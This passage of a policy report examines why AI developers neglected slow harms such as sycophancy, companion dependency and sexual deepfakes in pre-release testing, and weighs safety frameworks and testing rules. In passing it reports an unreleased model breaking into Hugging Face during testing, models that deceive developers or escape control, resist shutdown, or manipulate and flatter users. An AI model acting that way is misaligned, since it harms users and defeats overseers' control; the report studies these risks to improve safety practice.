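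They also compared the harms with earlier lists and found only one that was not on them. They called it "overburdening ecosystems", or filling a space meant for human work with machine-made material. For instance, several magazines received so many poor AI-written stories that they closed their online submissions.

These results are only limited evidence that almost nothing was unforeseen, because Li and colleagues worked from public reports and could not see what developers had on their lists. It is also hard to define an unanticipated use of a program that people can use for almost anything. Some of the earlier lists do not predate the releases, and one had been tested on similar incident reports, so it was bound to fit these fairly well.

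More seriously, the databases define an incident as a single event, so they seldom include harms that build up gradually. Li and colleagues give psychological addiction and isolation as examples, and say these may fall mostly on users. Reporters also tend to prefer sensational stories, such as deepfakes of famous people. The figures are therefore good evidence that malicious use was common, as developers had expected, but they provide little evidence about delusions or dependence. The databases are likely to miss these harms for much the same reason developers did, which is that they involve no attacker and may not happen on any particular day.

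### What the public noticed

Perhaps ordinary users could have told developers what to expect. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 960 Americans in August 2025 about an imaginary chatbot called Waso. Each person read one of 24 short scenarios, such as someone asking Waso for a recipe without nuts. Half the participants learned only how someone was using Waso and had to say what could go wrong.

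About 28% of these answers mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output, and 27% mentioned hallucination. Very few people mentioned malicious use, although it was the most common cause in the incident study, and few mentioned unanticipated uses. One participant wrote that AI had helped cure psychological problems, and mentioned using chatbots "as companions and for emotional support" only as a benefit.

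The survey measured what came to mind in a particular situation rather than what participants would forecast, and it took place nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared. In most scenarios the participant was the user, which made it less natural to imagine someone misusing Waso. No scenario involved companionship or a long personal conversation. About 93% of the participants already used generative AI, a much larger share than among Americans generally.

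Even with these limits, the results suggest that users asked what might go wrong will mainly mention wrong answers, which they can see for themselves. Asking them would not have produced a warning about delusions. But a developer can also ask a psychiatrist, so a competent one could still foresee a harm that the public overlooks.

### GPT-2, the model OpenAI held back

OpenAI gave one of the best-known warnings that did not come true. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, an early language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. It withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news articles, impersonate others and automate spam. It published a small version first and larger ones over the following months. In November it released the full model, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

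The delay can't explain why so little misuse occurred after the full model became available. In August 2019, two graduates of Brown University published their own copy, of about the same size, and no wave of fake news followed. None followed OpenAI's own release in November either. The delay may still have been worthwhile because it gave researchers time to study how to detect machine-written text.

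A more likely explanation is that GPT-2 did not write well enough. Its longer texts often drifted off topic, and a propagandist could hire people who wrote better. Later models were good enough. The magazines that closed their submissions in 2023 had received a flood of machine-written text, similar to what OpenAI had feared, although the senders mostly wanted to earn a little money rather than mislead the public.

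The warning was wrong about GPT-2 but partly right about its successors, so anyone who counts failed predictions has to decide how long to wait before calling one a failure. The danger depended on how well the model wrote, so a false alarm about one model is a reason for developers to repeat the test on the next.

### Deepfakes and the elections of 2024

The other forecast, made by many more people, was that deepfakes would mislead voters. Lawyers, politicians and journalists warned of this from 2018 onwards. In January 2024, with elections due in dozens of countries, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, citing AI as one reason. That month, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary.

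People did make political deepfakes, and quite a few are among the 499 incidents. But researchers who looked for an effect on election results did not find one. The Alan Turing Institute identified 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during the British, French and European elections of that year, and found no evidence that they had changed an outcome. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world and saw no intent to deceive in half of them. Some politicians, for instance, had used AI openly in their own campaigns.

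This evidence has limits too. Researchers can count public posts but not what people forward to each other privately, and they can't easily tell why someone voted as they did. They could miss a small effect in a close election. The results also apply to the tools of 2024, which were much worse than today's. The evidence still contradicts the expectation that deepfakes would throw that year's elections into chaos.

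The case for precautions is stronger here than with GPT-2. In February 2024, 20 technology companies agreed to act against deceptive AI content in elections. OpenAI later estimated that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the American candidates and President Biden in the month before the vote. Meta reported refusing 590,000. Many of these requests were surely jokes rather than attempts at deception, which makes the numbers less impressive.

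Determined forgers could also use Stable Diffusion, which was free to download, or, from August 2024, Grok, which made pictures of the candidates with few restrictions. The refusals probably reduced the number of political deepfakes, but they can't explain why the ones that circulated had so little visible effect. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that the supply of fakes was never the main limit on misinformation. People could already mislead voters with an old photograph and a false caption, and such material works best on those who want to believe it.

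Warnings about sexual deepfakes came true, while warnings about political deepfakes mostly did not, at least in 2024. The outcomes differed because a political deepfake has to convince people who have other sources of information and often a firm opinion. A sexual deepfake can do harm even when viewers know it is fake, so better detection and a sceptical public do much less to prevent that harm.

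## Why known risks were left out of pre-release tests

Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind listed 21 risks of language models. Less than three years later, she and other researchers at the company reported finding dozens of tests for some such risks and very few for others.

### More than 200 safety tests

In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (2024), Rauh, Marchal and colleagues collected more than 200 safety tests used on generative AI and published between January 2018 and mid-December 2023. They sorted the tests by kind of output, by risk and by level.

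*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) separates three levels of testing: what the model produces, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society. For sycophancy, a tester could check whether a chatbot praises bad business plans, whether users then go ahead with those plans, or whether more small businesses fail.

| Sorted by | Well covered | Thinly covered |
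|---|---|---|
| Kind of output | Text | Sound (four tests) and video (none) |
| Risk | Unfair or offensive content (95 tests) | Malicious use, harm to people's autonomy, and social, economic and environmental harm |
| Level | The model's output | Effects on users and on society |

Sexual deepfakes, companion dependency, the ELIZA effect and sycophancy fall mainly in areas that few tests cover. Rauh and colleagues use deepfake images as their example of malicious use. Harm to autonomy includes exploiting people's psychological weaknesses, and their example is a system that becomes someone's trusted partner and nudges them into unsafe behaviour. The few tests in this area were at least more likely than most to go beyond the model's output.

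The study counted only published tests, in English. Developers may run others privately, and one good test can be more useful than 20 poor ones. Of the 95 tests of unfair or offensive content, 23% measured bias by checking whether a model associated certain jobs with men or women, which doesn't measure how it treats old or disabled people. But if nobody has published a test for a risk, a developer has to build one before measuring that risk. Rauh and colleagues concluded that such harms often go unmeasured, or that developers measure them without reporting it.

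### Ten papers out of 18,000

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched technical reports and system cards from 2022 to 2025 for words connected with various risks. The documents covered seven model families, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Developers discussed hate speech from the start and gave more attention to cyberattacks and weapons in the last two years. Addiction, loss of skills and other threats to users' minds were "distinctly underplayed".

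The researchers also searched the titles and abstracts of papers at the leading AI conferences. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 were on AI safety, and ten dealt with threats to thinking or mental health.

A keyword search can miss relevant work. A paper on sycophancy may never mention mental health, and psychologists publish elsewhere. But even a few dozen more papers would leave the count low.

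Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons for the neglect. Companies attend first to what the law requires and what helps them sell. Some harms are easier to see than others. Researchers prefer problems on which they can make quick progress, and academics tend to follow the industry's interests. Chalkidis and Søgaard say this list rests heavily on their own perception, but the developers' documents support much of it.

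### Tests added since 2024

The gap between known risks and pre-release tests has narrowed. OpenAI added tests for sycophancy, emotional reliance and signs of psychosis or mania in 2025, and tests using long conversations with simulated users in 2026.

Researchers outside the companies have added tests too. *CogManip* (2026) scores 13 models for 15 manipulative strategies in multi-turn conversations across 1,000 scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V3.2 scored highest. Highly capable models were mostly more manipulative, but GPT-5.4 was an exception, so a developer can apparently make a model more capable without making it more manipulative.

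Most of these tests still examine the model's replies rather than their effects on readers. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) calls the methods for measuring manipulation limited and the standards "still nascent".

### OpenAI's five criteria

Several large developers have published frontier safety frameworks, which are rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release without further protection. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 15, 2025) closely tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. The tests for these capabilities are blocking tests, because OpenAI promises not to release a model that crosses a "High" threshold in any of the three areas until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

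To get onto this list, a risk must be "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". The framework explains each term:

- **Plausible:** someone can describe how the capability would lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** a test of the model's capability closely tracks the danger.
- **Severe:** thousands of people could die or suffer grave injury, or the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.
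- **Net new:** people could not do the same thing, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the harm is felt at once, or no feasible remedy exists.

The table applies these criteria to the four harms, but the judgements are not OpenAI's. The table combines "plausible" with "severe" because the framework requires a plausible route to severe harm.

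| Harm | Plausible and severe? | Measurable? | Net new? | Instantaneous or irremediable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Only if psychological injury can be "grave" | Yes | Yes, in scale and cost | Yes |
| ELIZA effect | No | Partly, by asking users | Only in scale | No |
| Companion dependency | Possibly | Poorly | Mostly in scale | Usually not |
| Sycophancy | Possibly | Yes | Mostly in scale | Usually not |

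Sexual deepfakes come closest to meeting the criteria. People could make them in 2017, but nobody could have made millions in nine days. Victims also can't get a picture back once strangers have copied it. Whether the harm counts as severe depends on what "grave injury" means. If it includes lasting psychological injury, an image generator with millions of users could pass the threshold of thousands of victims.

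Companion dependency might pass it too. OpenAI estimated that about 1.2 million users a week showed heightened emotional attachment to its chatbot. If dependence gravely harmed one in 400 of them, that would be 3,000 people. But the risk must also be measurable, and nobody knows the real share. OpenAI's study with MIT could not establish which of the chatbot's behaviours were harmful.

Sycophancy is easy to measure but usually does not meet the last criterion, since OpenAI could withdraw a flattering model within days. The ELIZA effect is a user's belief that a chatbot understands them, which is not itself an injury but may lead to one.

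The last criterion therefore excludes most slow harms. This is partly reasonable, because a company has time to notice and correct a slow harm, provided it is looking for it, but cannot undo an epidemic.

OpenAI says it set a high bar for including risks in its framework so that the most severe ones would get proportionate attention, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. A harm outside the framework could therefore still have had a test capable of blocking release. In practice, though, such harms got weaker treatment. After the sycophantic update, OpenAI admitted that its process for reviewing general behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than the one for the risks it tracked.

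In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the framework "only applies to specific named and measurable things that might go wrong". This is a fair criticism of any list of risks, though a company needs one to write tests.

### Persuasion leaves the list

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework also dropped persuasion, a category that the first version, from December 2023, had tracked. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

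OpenAI's reasons were that persuasion did not meet the five criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would continue to forbid political manipulation, investigate misuse, and study the "persuasive and relational capabilities" of its models, including their effects on emotional well-being.

Ten days later, OpenAI finished releasing the update that made its model flatter users. Keeping the persuasion category might not have helped, because a test of whether a model can change people's minds could easily miss a model that agrees with everybody. The framework also applied only to releases with a plausible chance of crossing a capability threshold that existing safeguards did not cover, so a new personality for an old model would not normally qualify.

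### Manipulation comes back as misuse

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. It lists "harmful manipulation", mainly influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its other framework a year earlier, and probably included this related risk because of the law.

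The law has not produced much of a test. The document describes three tiers of danger for cyberattacks and for weapons, but none for manipulation. It calls OpenAI's approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

The document also sets a minimum severity. It covers, for example, a model that materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in a single incident. Sixty deaths over a year, each after a separate conversation, would probably not count as a single incident.

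Under its framework, Google DeepMind tests its models for signs that they are reaching "critical capability levels", and says it prepares plans in advance to reduce the risk when they do. In September 2025, it added a level for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), this level covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts that Google has identified.

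This threshold is met only when a person misuses the model, the effect is large and systematic, and the stakes are high. A chatbot that flatters lonely users without anyone directing it to would probably not meet it, however many users it affected. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, still lists manipulation under misuse.

Google's testing method is more promising than its definition. Google DeepMind (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers measure people's attitudes, assign them at random to one of three groups, and then measure their attitudes again, along with their behaviour. One group uses no AI, the second talks to a model explicitly steered towards manipulation, and the third talks to a model without that explicit steering.

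This is fairly close to what Weizenbaum proposed in 1966. The third group is especially relevant to ordinary users, because it might reveal manipulation that nobody asked for. With different questions, the same design could measure whether people come to think a chatbot cares about them. Google, like OpenAI, still calls its manipulation threshold "exploratory".

### Two kinds of culprit

The *Preparedness Framework* describes safeguards against harm from "a malicious user" and from "a misaligned model" acting on its own. When someone grows dependent on a friendly chatbot, there may be no malicious user, and the model may be doing roughly what its developer wanted.

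The framework's examples of misalignment are models that deceive their developers or escape their control, and its tests are based on those examples. Sycophancy could also be called misalignment, as Cotra more or less did in 2021, since the model pursues approval at the user's expense. OpenAI tries to find the most that an adversary could get from a model, so it tests a version that hardly ever refuses, at the highest settings.

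Testing whether a model can do something when told to makes sense for weapons, but it would be nearly useless for flattery, because any chatbot can flatter on request. A tester needs to know whether the model, with its normal settings, flatters users without being asked, for example when one shows it a mediocre poem.

Even extensive testing can miss a harm that affects few users. According to OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 outside red teamers tested GPT-4o before its launch. They came from 29 countries, spoke 45 languages, and had access to versions of the model for several months. If 0.15% of users show heightened attachment, a random sample of 100 ordinary users would have only a 14% chance of including at least one such user.

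Planning for malicious users doesn't guarantee a test either. Sexual deepfakes are a clear example of malicious use, but xAI released its photo editor in December 2025 without publishing any test of it.

OpenAI is now rewriting its framework, for reasons unconnected with the four harms. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI also suspected that its upcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

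In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing framework to classify the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, has a section on protecting the public against "misuse and misalignment at scale". The company now routinely tests for emotional reliance, but it still publicly describes the most serious risks as misuse and misalignment.

### Borrowed tests and short deadlines

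Developers in a hurry tend to reuse existing tests. Rauh and colleagues trace what happened to Winogender and WinoBias, two sets of sentences that test whether a program can work out whom a pronoun refers to. In "The engineer thanked the nurse because she had helped", for instance, the program must decide who "she" is. If it picks the nurse only because it associates nurses with women, it will get other sentences wrong.

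The sentences are a narrow test of grammar, but developers began to use them as a general test of social bias, a much broader problem, because the results show how strongly a program links jobs with gender. The idea then spread to image generators, including DALL-E 2. The test became a standard measure of bias partly because it was available.

Reusing existing tests saves work and lets developers compare models. But as everyone refines those tests, testing for risks that lack one falls further behind each year. This helps explain why developers neglected dependence, for which few tests existed, but not why they neglected sycophancy, since researchers had put suitable test questions online by 2023.

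Frequent releases also leave less time to test for harms that develop slowly. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it was releasing better models "more often than ever" and needed automated tests that could keep up. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. A four-week trial like the one with MIT would have taken 40% of the time between updates, not counting the analysis.

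An automated test takes hours, so it fits the release schedule, but it can't follow a person over several months. Chalkidis and Søgaard point out that most other risks don't require looking across many conversations. For example, a tester can tell whether a reply contains a racial slur by reading that reply alone.

### Features that count as improvements

Some features that may make a chatbot hard to give up are also ones people like. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe a survey by Zhou and Zhang of 529 members of Chinese online communities. People who found a system more human-like and more personal felt more attached to it, and attachment was the main predictor of addiction. The survey can't establish causation. Zhou and Zhang advised developers to strengthen these features, even though their own results linked them to addiction.

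A developer can make the same mistake without bad intentions, because dependence and success both make users return more often. To tell the two apart, engineers need a measure on which a more popular model can score worse.

In April 2025 OpenAI's pre-release tests included no specific measure of sycophancy. OpenAI wrote afterwards that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" to show the problem in enough detail.

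Safety tests that count only forbidden content can also miss known risks. A chatbot that tells a user every night how much it enjoys their company will get a perfect score on such tests because it breaks no rule against violence or hate speech.

### Who warns and who decides

OpenAI has a formal process for making decisions based on test results for the risks it tracks. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, staff compile the results in a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The group recommends what to do, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees these decisions. Any employee can report a suspected violation of the framework.

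In April 2025, staff had no equally formal way to raise concerns about flattery or loneliness. A chatbot that flatters people does not violate the framework, so staff had no violation to report. Managers were therefore free to set aside the Model Behavior team's doubts.

Outsiders are even further from release decisions. Østergaard published an editorial in a psychiatric journal, and the 15 groups that warned about Grok wrote to regulators. Neither could be sure that the people who approved releases would read the warning. Even at Google DeepMind, where researchers listed the risks and then documented the missing tests, publishing a paper did not oblige anyone to run a test before the next release.

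The frameworks leave most of these judgements to the companies. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, calls the April 2026 version an improvement but finds its new governance section "thin". It says the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. Insiders know the models best and can act quickly, but the people who judge whether a risk needs a test that could block release work for the company that would have to delay its product.

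### The developers' reasons

The best argument for the developers' priorities is that catastrophes are so much worse than other harms. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping someone start an epidemic that kills a million people, the expected toll is 100 deaths, even though the epidemic will almost certainly not happen. A developer who ignored this risk because nobody had yet died of it would make a serious mistake.

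Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face in 2026, because it had underestimated what the model could do. "For AI, you should expect the unexpected," said Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The break-in surprised OpenAI even though cyberattacks were among the three dangers it tracked most closely.

This is a good reason to spend most of a testing budget on catastrophic risks, but a weaker reason to spend nothing on other risks, since a first test for sycophancy may well prevent more harm than another test of whether a model will help with weapons.

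Safety checks also vary greatly in the resources they need. Constantin estimates that OpenAI's new monitoring requires roughly 20% more computing, and the company has made it mandatory for its most capable training runs. Grading a few hundred replies for flattery would take very little by comparison. Testing for dependence could mean following thousands of users for months, so the shortage of time is a real obstacle there.

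Developers can also say that they followed the evidence on how people used their products. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite a survey based on Reddit posts that ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI in 2025. But a report on ChatGPT usage, which OpenAI helped to write, found that practical guidance, writing and looking for information made up nearly 78% of use. People may be more likely to post about a chatbot that comforted them than about one that rewrote an email. A developer who ranked risks by volume of use would therefore have ranked companionship low, although even 1% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would be eight million people.

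Finally, some harms appear only when people use the product. OpenAI says that real-world use helps it notice "subtle or emerging issues", such as changes in tone. Rauh and colleagues largely agree, writing that even the most rigorous tests will miss some harms, especially in systems that people can use for almost anything. They say developers need to keep monitoring a system after release and be ready to suspend it.

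Monitoring a chatbot for problems after release helps only later users. That may be acceptable for an irritating change of tone, which OpenAI can reverse in a day, but a user who stops taking medication on a chatbot's advice may be harmed before anyone notices.

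## What the record implies for choosing threat models

A developer can spend its safety budget on testing before a release or on detecting and undoing harm afterward. The best split depends partly on how often people foresee harms, because a developer can test for a harm only if somebody has described it. Otherwise, it can only try to notice the harm early and act quickly.

### Two remedies

The first remedy is to build threat models from what people already know. A developer would review published warnings, the history of similar technologies and its own staff's objections. It would then either test for each risk they raise or publish its reason for not doing so.

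Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that developers should choose which threats to study partly by looking at how, and how much, people use chatbots. They also want regulation, because they see no economic reason for a company to encourage its users to log off. Li and colleagues, who studied 499 incidents, argue that outside bodies will probably have to reward or force developers to protect people who never chose to use the software.

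This remedy works only if good warnings exist and somebody can turn them into tests. Both were true of sycophancy by 2023 and of sexual deepfakes well before then, but only partly true of dependence, which may take months to appear.

The remedy also assumes that developers will give honest reasons for the tests they skip. Companies on the London stock exchange have followed a similar rule, "comply or explain", since the 1990s. In a 2010 study, Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud found that companies often gave standard, uninformative explanations for departing from the governance code. An AI developer could likewise label every risk it didn't want to measure "low priority", so its reasons would have to be specific enough for outsiders to dispute.

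Supporters of the second remedy expect surprises, so they focus on releasing a system in stages, monitoring it, collecting reports of harm and withdrawing it quickly if necessary. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge made the classic argument that people can't see most of a technology's bad effects until it is widely used, and that by then it is hard to change. He therefore favoured decisions that are easy to reverse. OpenAI made a related argument in 2023, writing that it could not predict every use or abuse of its technology and needed to learn from real-world use.

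Testing before release can miss serious harms. American regulators require trials before they approve a drug, but Nicholas Downing and colleagues found that 71 of the 222 new treatments approved from 2001 to 2010 (32%) later had a safety problem serious enough for a withdrawal, a prominent new warning or a public alert. Chatbot developers test far less thoroughly than drug companies, so they should expect to miss some harms too.

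Releasing in stages can prevent a great deal of harm. Suppose a flaw seriously harms one user in 100,000 each week, and the developer takes two weeks to find it. The flaw would harm 10,000 people in that time if all 500 million users had the new version, but only 100 if the developer had started with 1% of them.

But the developer has to notice those 100 people among five million. OpenAI's A/B test in April 2025 was in effect a small staged release, and it failed because OpenAI was counting votes and return visits. Monitoring therefore needs a threat model as much as testing does, because somebody must decide which signs of trouble to look for. The second remedy also works only if the developer can undo the release, and Stability AI could not undo its own.

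### When a test is worth its cost

Here is a simple rule for deciding whether to run a test:

*p* × *L* × *q* > *C*

In this formula, *p* is the chance that the release will cause the harm if nobody tests for it, *L* is the size of that harm, and *C* is the cost of the test. The term *q* is the chance that the test result will lead to a change in the release that prevents the harm. If a test has an 80% chance of detecting a problem and managers have a 50% chance of acting on a bad result, *q* is 40%, assuming that the action they take works.

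The table applies the rule to a likely, moderate harm and an unlikely, catastrophic one. All the numbers are invented.

| | Flattery that leads to bad decisions | Help with a biological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the harm (*p*) | 50% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Size of the harm (*L*) | $10 million | $1 trillion |
| Expected harm (*p* × *L*) | $5 million | $10 million |
| Chance that the test prevents it (*q*) | 40% | 20% |
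| Value of the test | $2 million | $2 million |
| Cost of the test (*C*) | $200,000 | $1 million |
| Value per dollar spent | $10 | $2 |

Both tests are worth running. The expected harm from the weapon is twice as large as that from flattery, but the flattery test does five times as much good per dollar because it is cheaper and more likely to work. Different numbers could easily reverse this ranking.

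Suppose managers are so keen to launch that there is only a 5% chance they will act on a bad flattery result. Then *q* falls to 4% and the value of the test falls to $200,000, which only just covers its cost. If managers will release the model whatever the result, the test is worth nothing by this rule, even if it detects flattery perfectly. A developer in this position would gain more from a firm policy on bad results than from a better test.

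A test that can't stop a release may still have value that the rule leaves out. Engineers can use the result to improve the next version, and outsiders can use it to compare products.

The rule must also account for false alarms. Half of all versions are harmless, so if the flattery test wrongly fails 10% of those and each delay costs $1 million, false alarms add an average of $50,000 per version to the test's cost. The test is still well worth running at that cost, but false alarms could change that conclusion for a test that gives many of them before an expensive launch.

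### Where the rule fails

The rule gives the wrong answer if a developer counts only its own losses. Suppose the developer would bear 2% of the $10 million harm, through lost customers and lawsuits, while other people would bear the rest. The flattery test would then be worth $40,000 to the developer and cost $200,000, so the developer would skip it, even though the test's total value to everyone is ten times its cost.

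This problem is worst when the victims aren't customers. In most of the incidents Li and colleagues studied, the people or groups harmed had not used the system. In the largest category, which included impersonation and the loss of rights over one's likeness, the victims were outsiders in all but one case. A woman depicted in a sexual deepfake can't reduce the company's revenue by cancelling a subscription if she never had one. Fines and lawsuits can help by bringing the company's losses closer to hers.

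The rule also requires probabilities that nobody has. A developer can partly avoid this problem by calculating the lowest probability of harm that would justify the test, which is 5% for sycophancy. By 2023, published experiments had shown sycophancy in five leading chatbots, so no developer could reasonably have been confident that the chance of harm was below 5%.

For the weapon, the lowest probability is 1 in 200,000. No expert can reliably distinguish a chance of 1 in 200,000 from 1 in two million, so the answer depends on how cautious the developer wants to be. In such cases, British safety law requires a company to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable". The company may omit a precaution only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so a test that returned 80 cents for each dollar would probably still be required. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under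 the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting European AI law in a similar way.

Developers cannot use the rule to assign a value to a test for a harm that nobody has thought of, so they need other methods to find those harms.

### Methods for finding harms

One low-effort method is the premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularized. Before a launch, team members imagine that the product has failed badly, and each writes down why. The exercise makes use of hindsight bias, since people find it easier to explain an outcome they believe has happened. In experiments published in 1989, Deborah Mitchell, J. Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave longer and more concrete explanations for events presented as certain. This doesn't show that they predict better. But if OpenAI's staff had imagined withdrawing the April 2025 update, the team that already had misgivings about its tone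 would have had an occasion to describe them.

Formal forecasting has had disappointing results with AI. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with excellent records gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it about 9%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. But a developer can often write a threat model without predicting capabilities so precisely. In 2017, for example, Samantha Cole foresaw without a formal forecast that amateurs would use face-swapping software against people they knew.

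A developer can also ask a wider range of people about possible risks. A survey of 960 Americans by Li and colleagues gives some support for this, because participants named many kinds of risks when given a specific situation. But they often missed problems caused by the developer's earlier choices, such as how it collected data. Li and colleagues also cite a study of image generators by Jonas Oppenlaender and colleagues, in which participants knew about risks to society, such as job losses, but were "oblivious" to legal risks they might face themselves.

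A panel's makeup may therefore matter more than its size. Suppose an ordinary tester has a 1% chance of thinking of chatbot-related delusions, and a psychiatrist has a 30% chance. If they think independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 ordinary testers raises the problem, and a 97% chance that at least one of ten psychiatrists does. These percentages are invented, but a psychiatrist, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, did raise the problem in 2023 after trying ChatGPT himself. For other harms, a developer might invite teachers, people who have used companion apps for years, or women whose pictures strangers have altered.

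Incident databases can confirm that a harm is real, but they are a poor basis for ranking harms. Of the 499 incidents, Li and colleagues classed 46 as involving sexualisation, five as emotional distress, one as over-reliance and one as addiction. A developer that ranked risks by these counts would test for sexual deepfakes fairly early and almost never test for dependence. The counts also leave out most of what developers discover in their own testing, because they have little reason to publish it. A confidential database might collect more of these findings. American aviation has had a confidential reporting system since 1976, and the research organisation MITRE is developing one for AI.

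A developer's own staff may also raise objections, but writing them down does not guarantee that anyone will act on them. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, warned in a memo that a faulty seal could cause "loss of human life". The night before the *Challenger* launch in January 1986, Boisjoly and other engineers advised against flying in cold weather. Managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died.

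The memo did let investigators establish who had known of the danger, which they still can't do for much of what OpenAI's staff discussed in 2020. A developer could go further and require whoever approves a release to first answer each serious objection in writing. The managers of the April 2025 update would then have had to explain why users' votes outweighed the Model Behavior team's doubts. They might have released it anyway, and there is little direct evidence that such a requirement improves decisions.

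Appointing someone to argue against every launch is probably a poor substitute for sincere dissent. In experiments by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, groups that heard a sincere dissenter had more original thoughts than groups with someone assigned to play devil's advocate. But sincere dissenters may need protection, because a written objection can become evidence in a lawsuit. A company's lawyers may prefer that employees raise doubts in conversation, or not at all.

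### Are there too many warnings to test?

A developer that used all these methods would have a very long list, since Thilo Hagendorff's review alone found 378 ethical issues. But reading a list takes much less time than testing everything on it. One person spending an hour on each issue could assess all 378 in about ten working weeks, and many would be duplicates, recommendations or problems that the developer already tests for.

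A developer can also reuse the most expensive parts of a test. Once it has a few thousand long conversations between its chatbot and simulated users, it can grade them for flattery, encouragement of dependence and support for delusions. Each additional grading costs much less than building the first test. The developer can then save slow, expensive trials with real people for the few harms that need them.

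False alarms are a more serious difficulty. Suppose a developer runs 100 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of failing a harmless model. A harmless model then has a 99.4% chance of failing at least one, so nearly all harmless models would be delayed if any failure stopped a release. If each failed test is repeated independently, and only a second failure of the same test stops the release, the chance of an unnecessary delay falls to about 22%. This is still high, and some dangerous models will pass the second test by luck. It is therefore sensible to let a single failure stop a release only when the possible harm is severe, and to treat other failures as a reason to investigate.

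### Do lists make developers look in the wrong places?

People may also object that a list directs attention to old problems, as it did when developers reused a narrow grammar test to measure bias. A team that passes every test on its list may also feel safer than it should.

The incident study by Li and colleagues is only limited evidence that the existing lists are complete, because it could hardly detect slow harms. A better approach is to reserve part of the budget for testers who work without a list and spend weeks with the system, though nobody knows how large that part should be.

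Each time an unexpected harm appears after a release, the developer could check whether anyone had warned of it. If clear warnings preceded 15 of the last 20 such harms, it should spend more on reading and testing. If they preceded only three, it should spend more on monitoring.

### What the European code requires

European law now combines both remedies. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by independent experts, describes one way to comply.

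Developers can choose whether to sign the code. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Meta declined, though it must still obey the Act. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* quotes Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, saying the code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

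Under the code, a developer compiles a list of possible risks before releasing a model. Suggested sources for the list include literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts, expert panels and interviews with members of the public, including vulnerable groups. The developer then decides which risks are systemic, writes scenarios for them and tests the model. Some tests must be open-ended, to find "unexpected behaviours". The developer must also monitor the model after release. Gradual release is one of the suggested safeguards.

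Once a developer classes a risk as systemic, it must set criteria for acceptable risk and may not release the model unless the risk meets them. So whether a bad result can stop the release depends largely on the second of the five steps from warning to release, listing the risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers must repeat the process before a significant update. A new personality could count as a significant update if it materially changed the model's tendencies and undermined the developer's earlier reasons for thinking the risk acceptable.

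The list always includes four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Manipulation here means "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers, so a chatbot that flatters a man about his cafe would probably not qualify.

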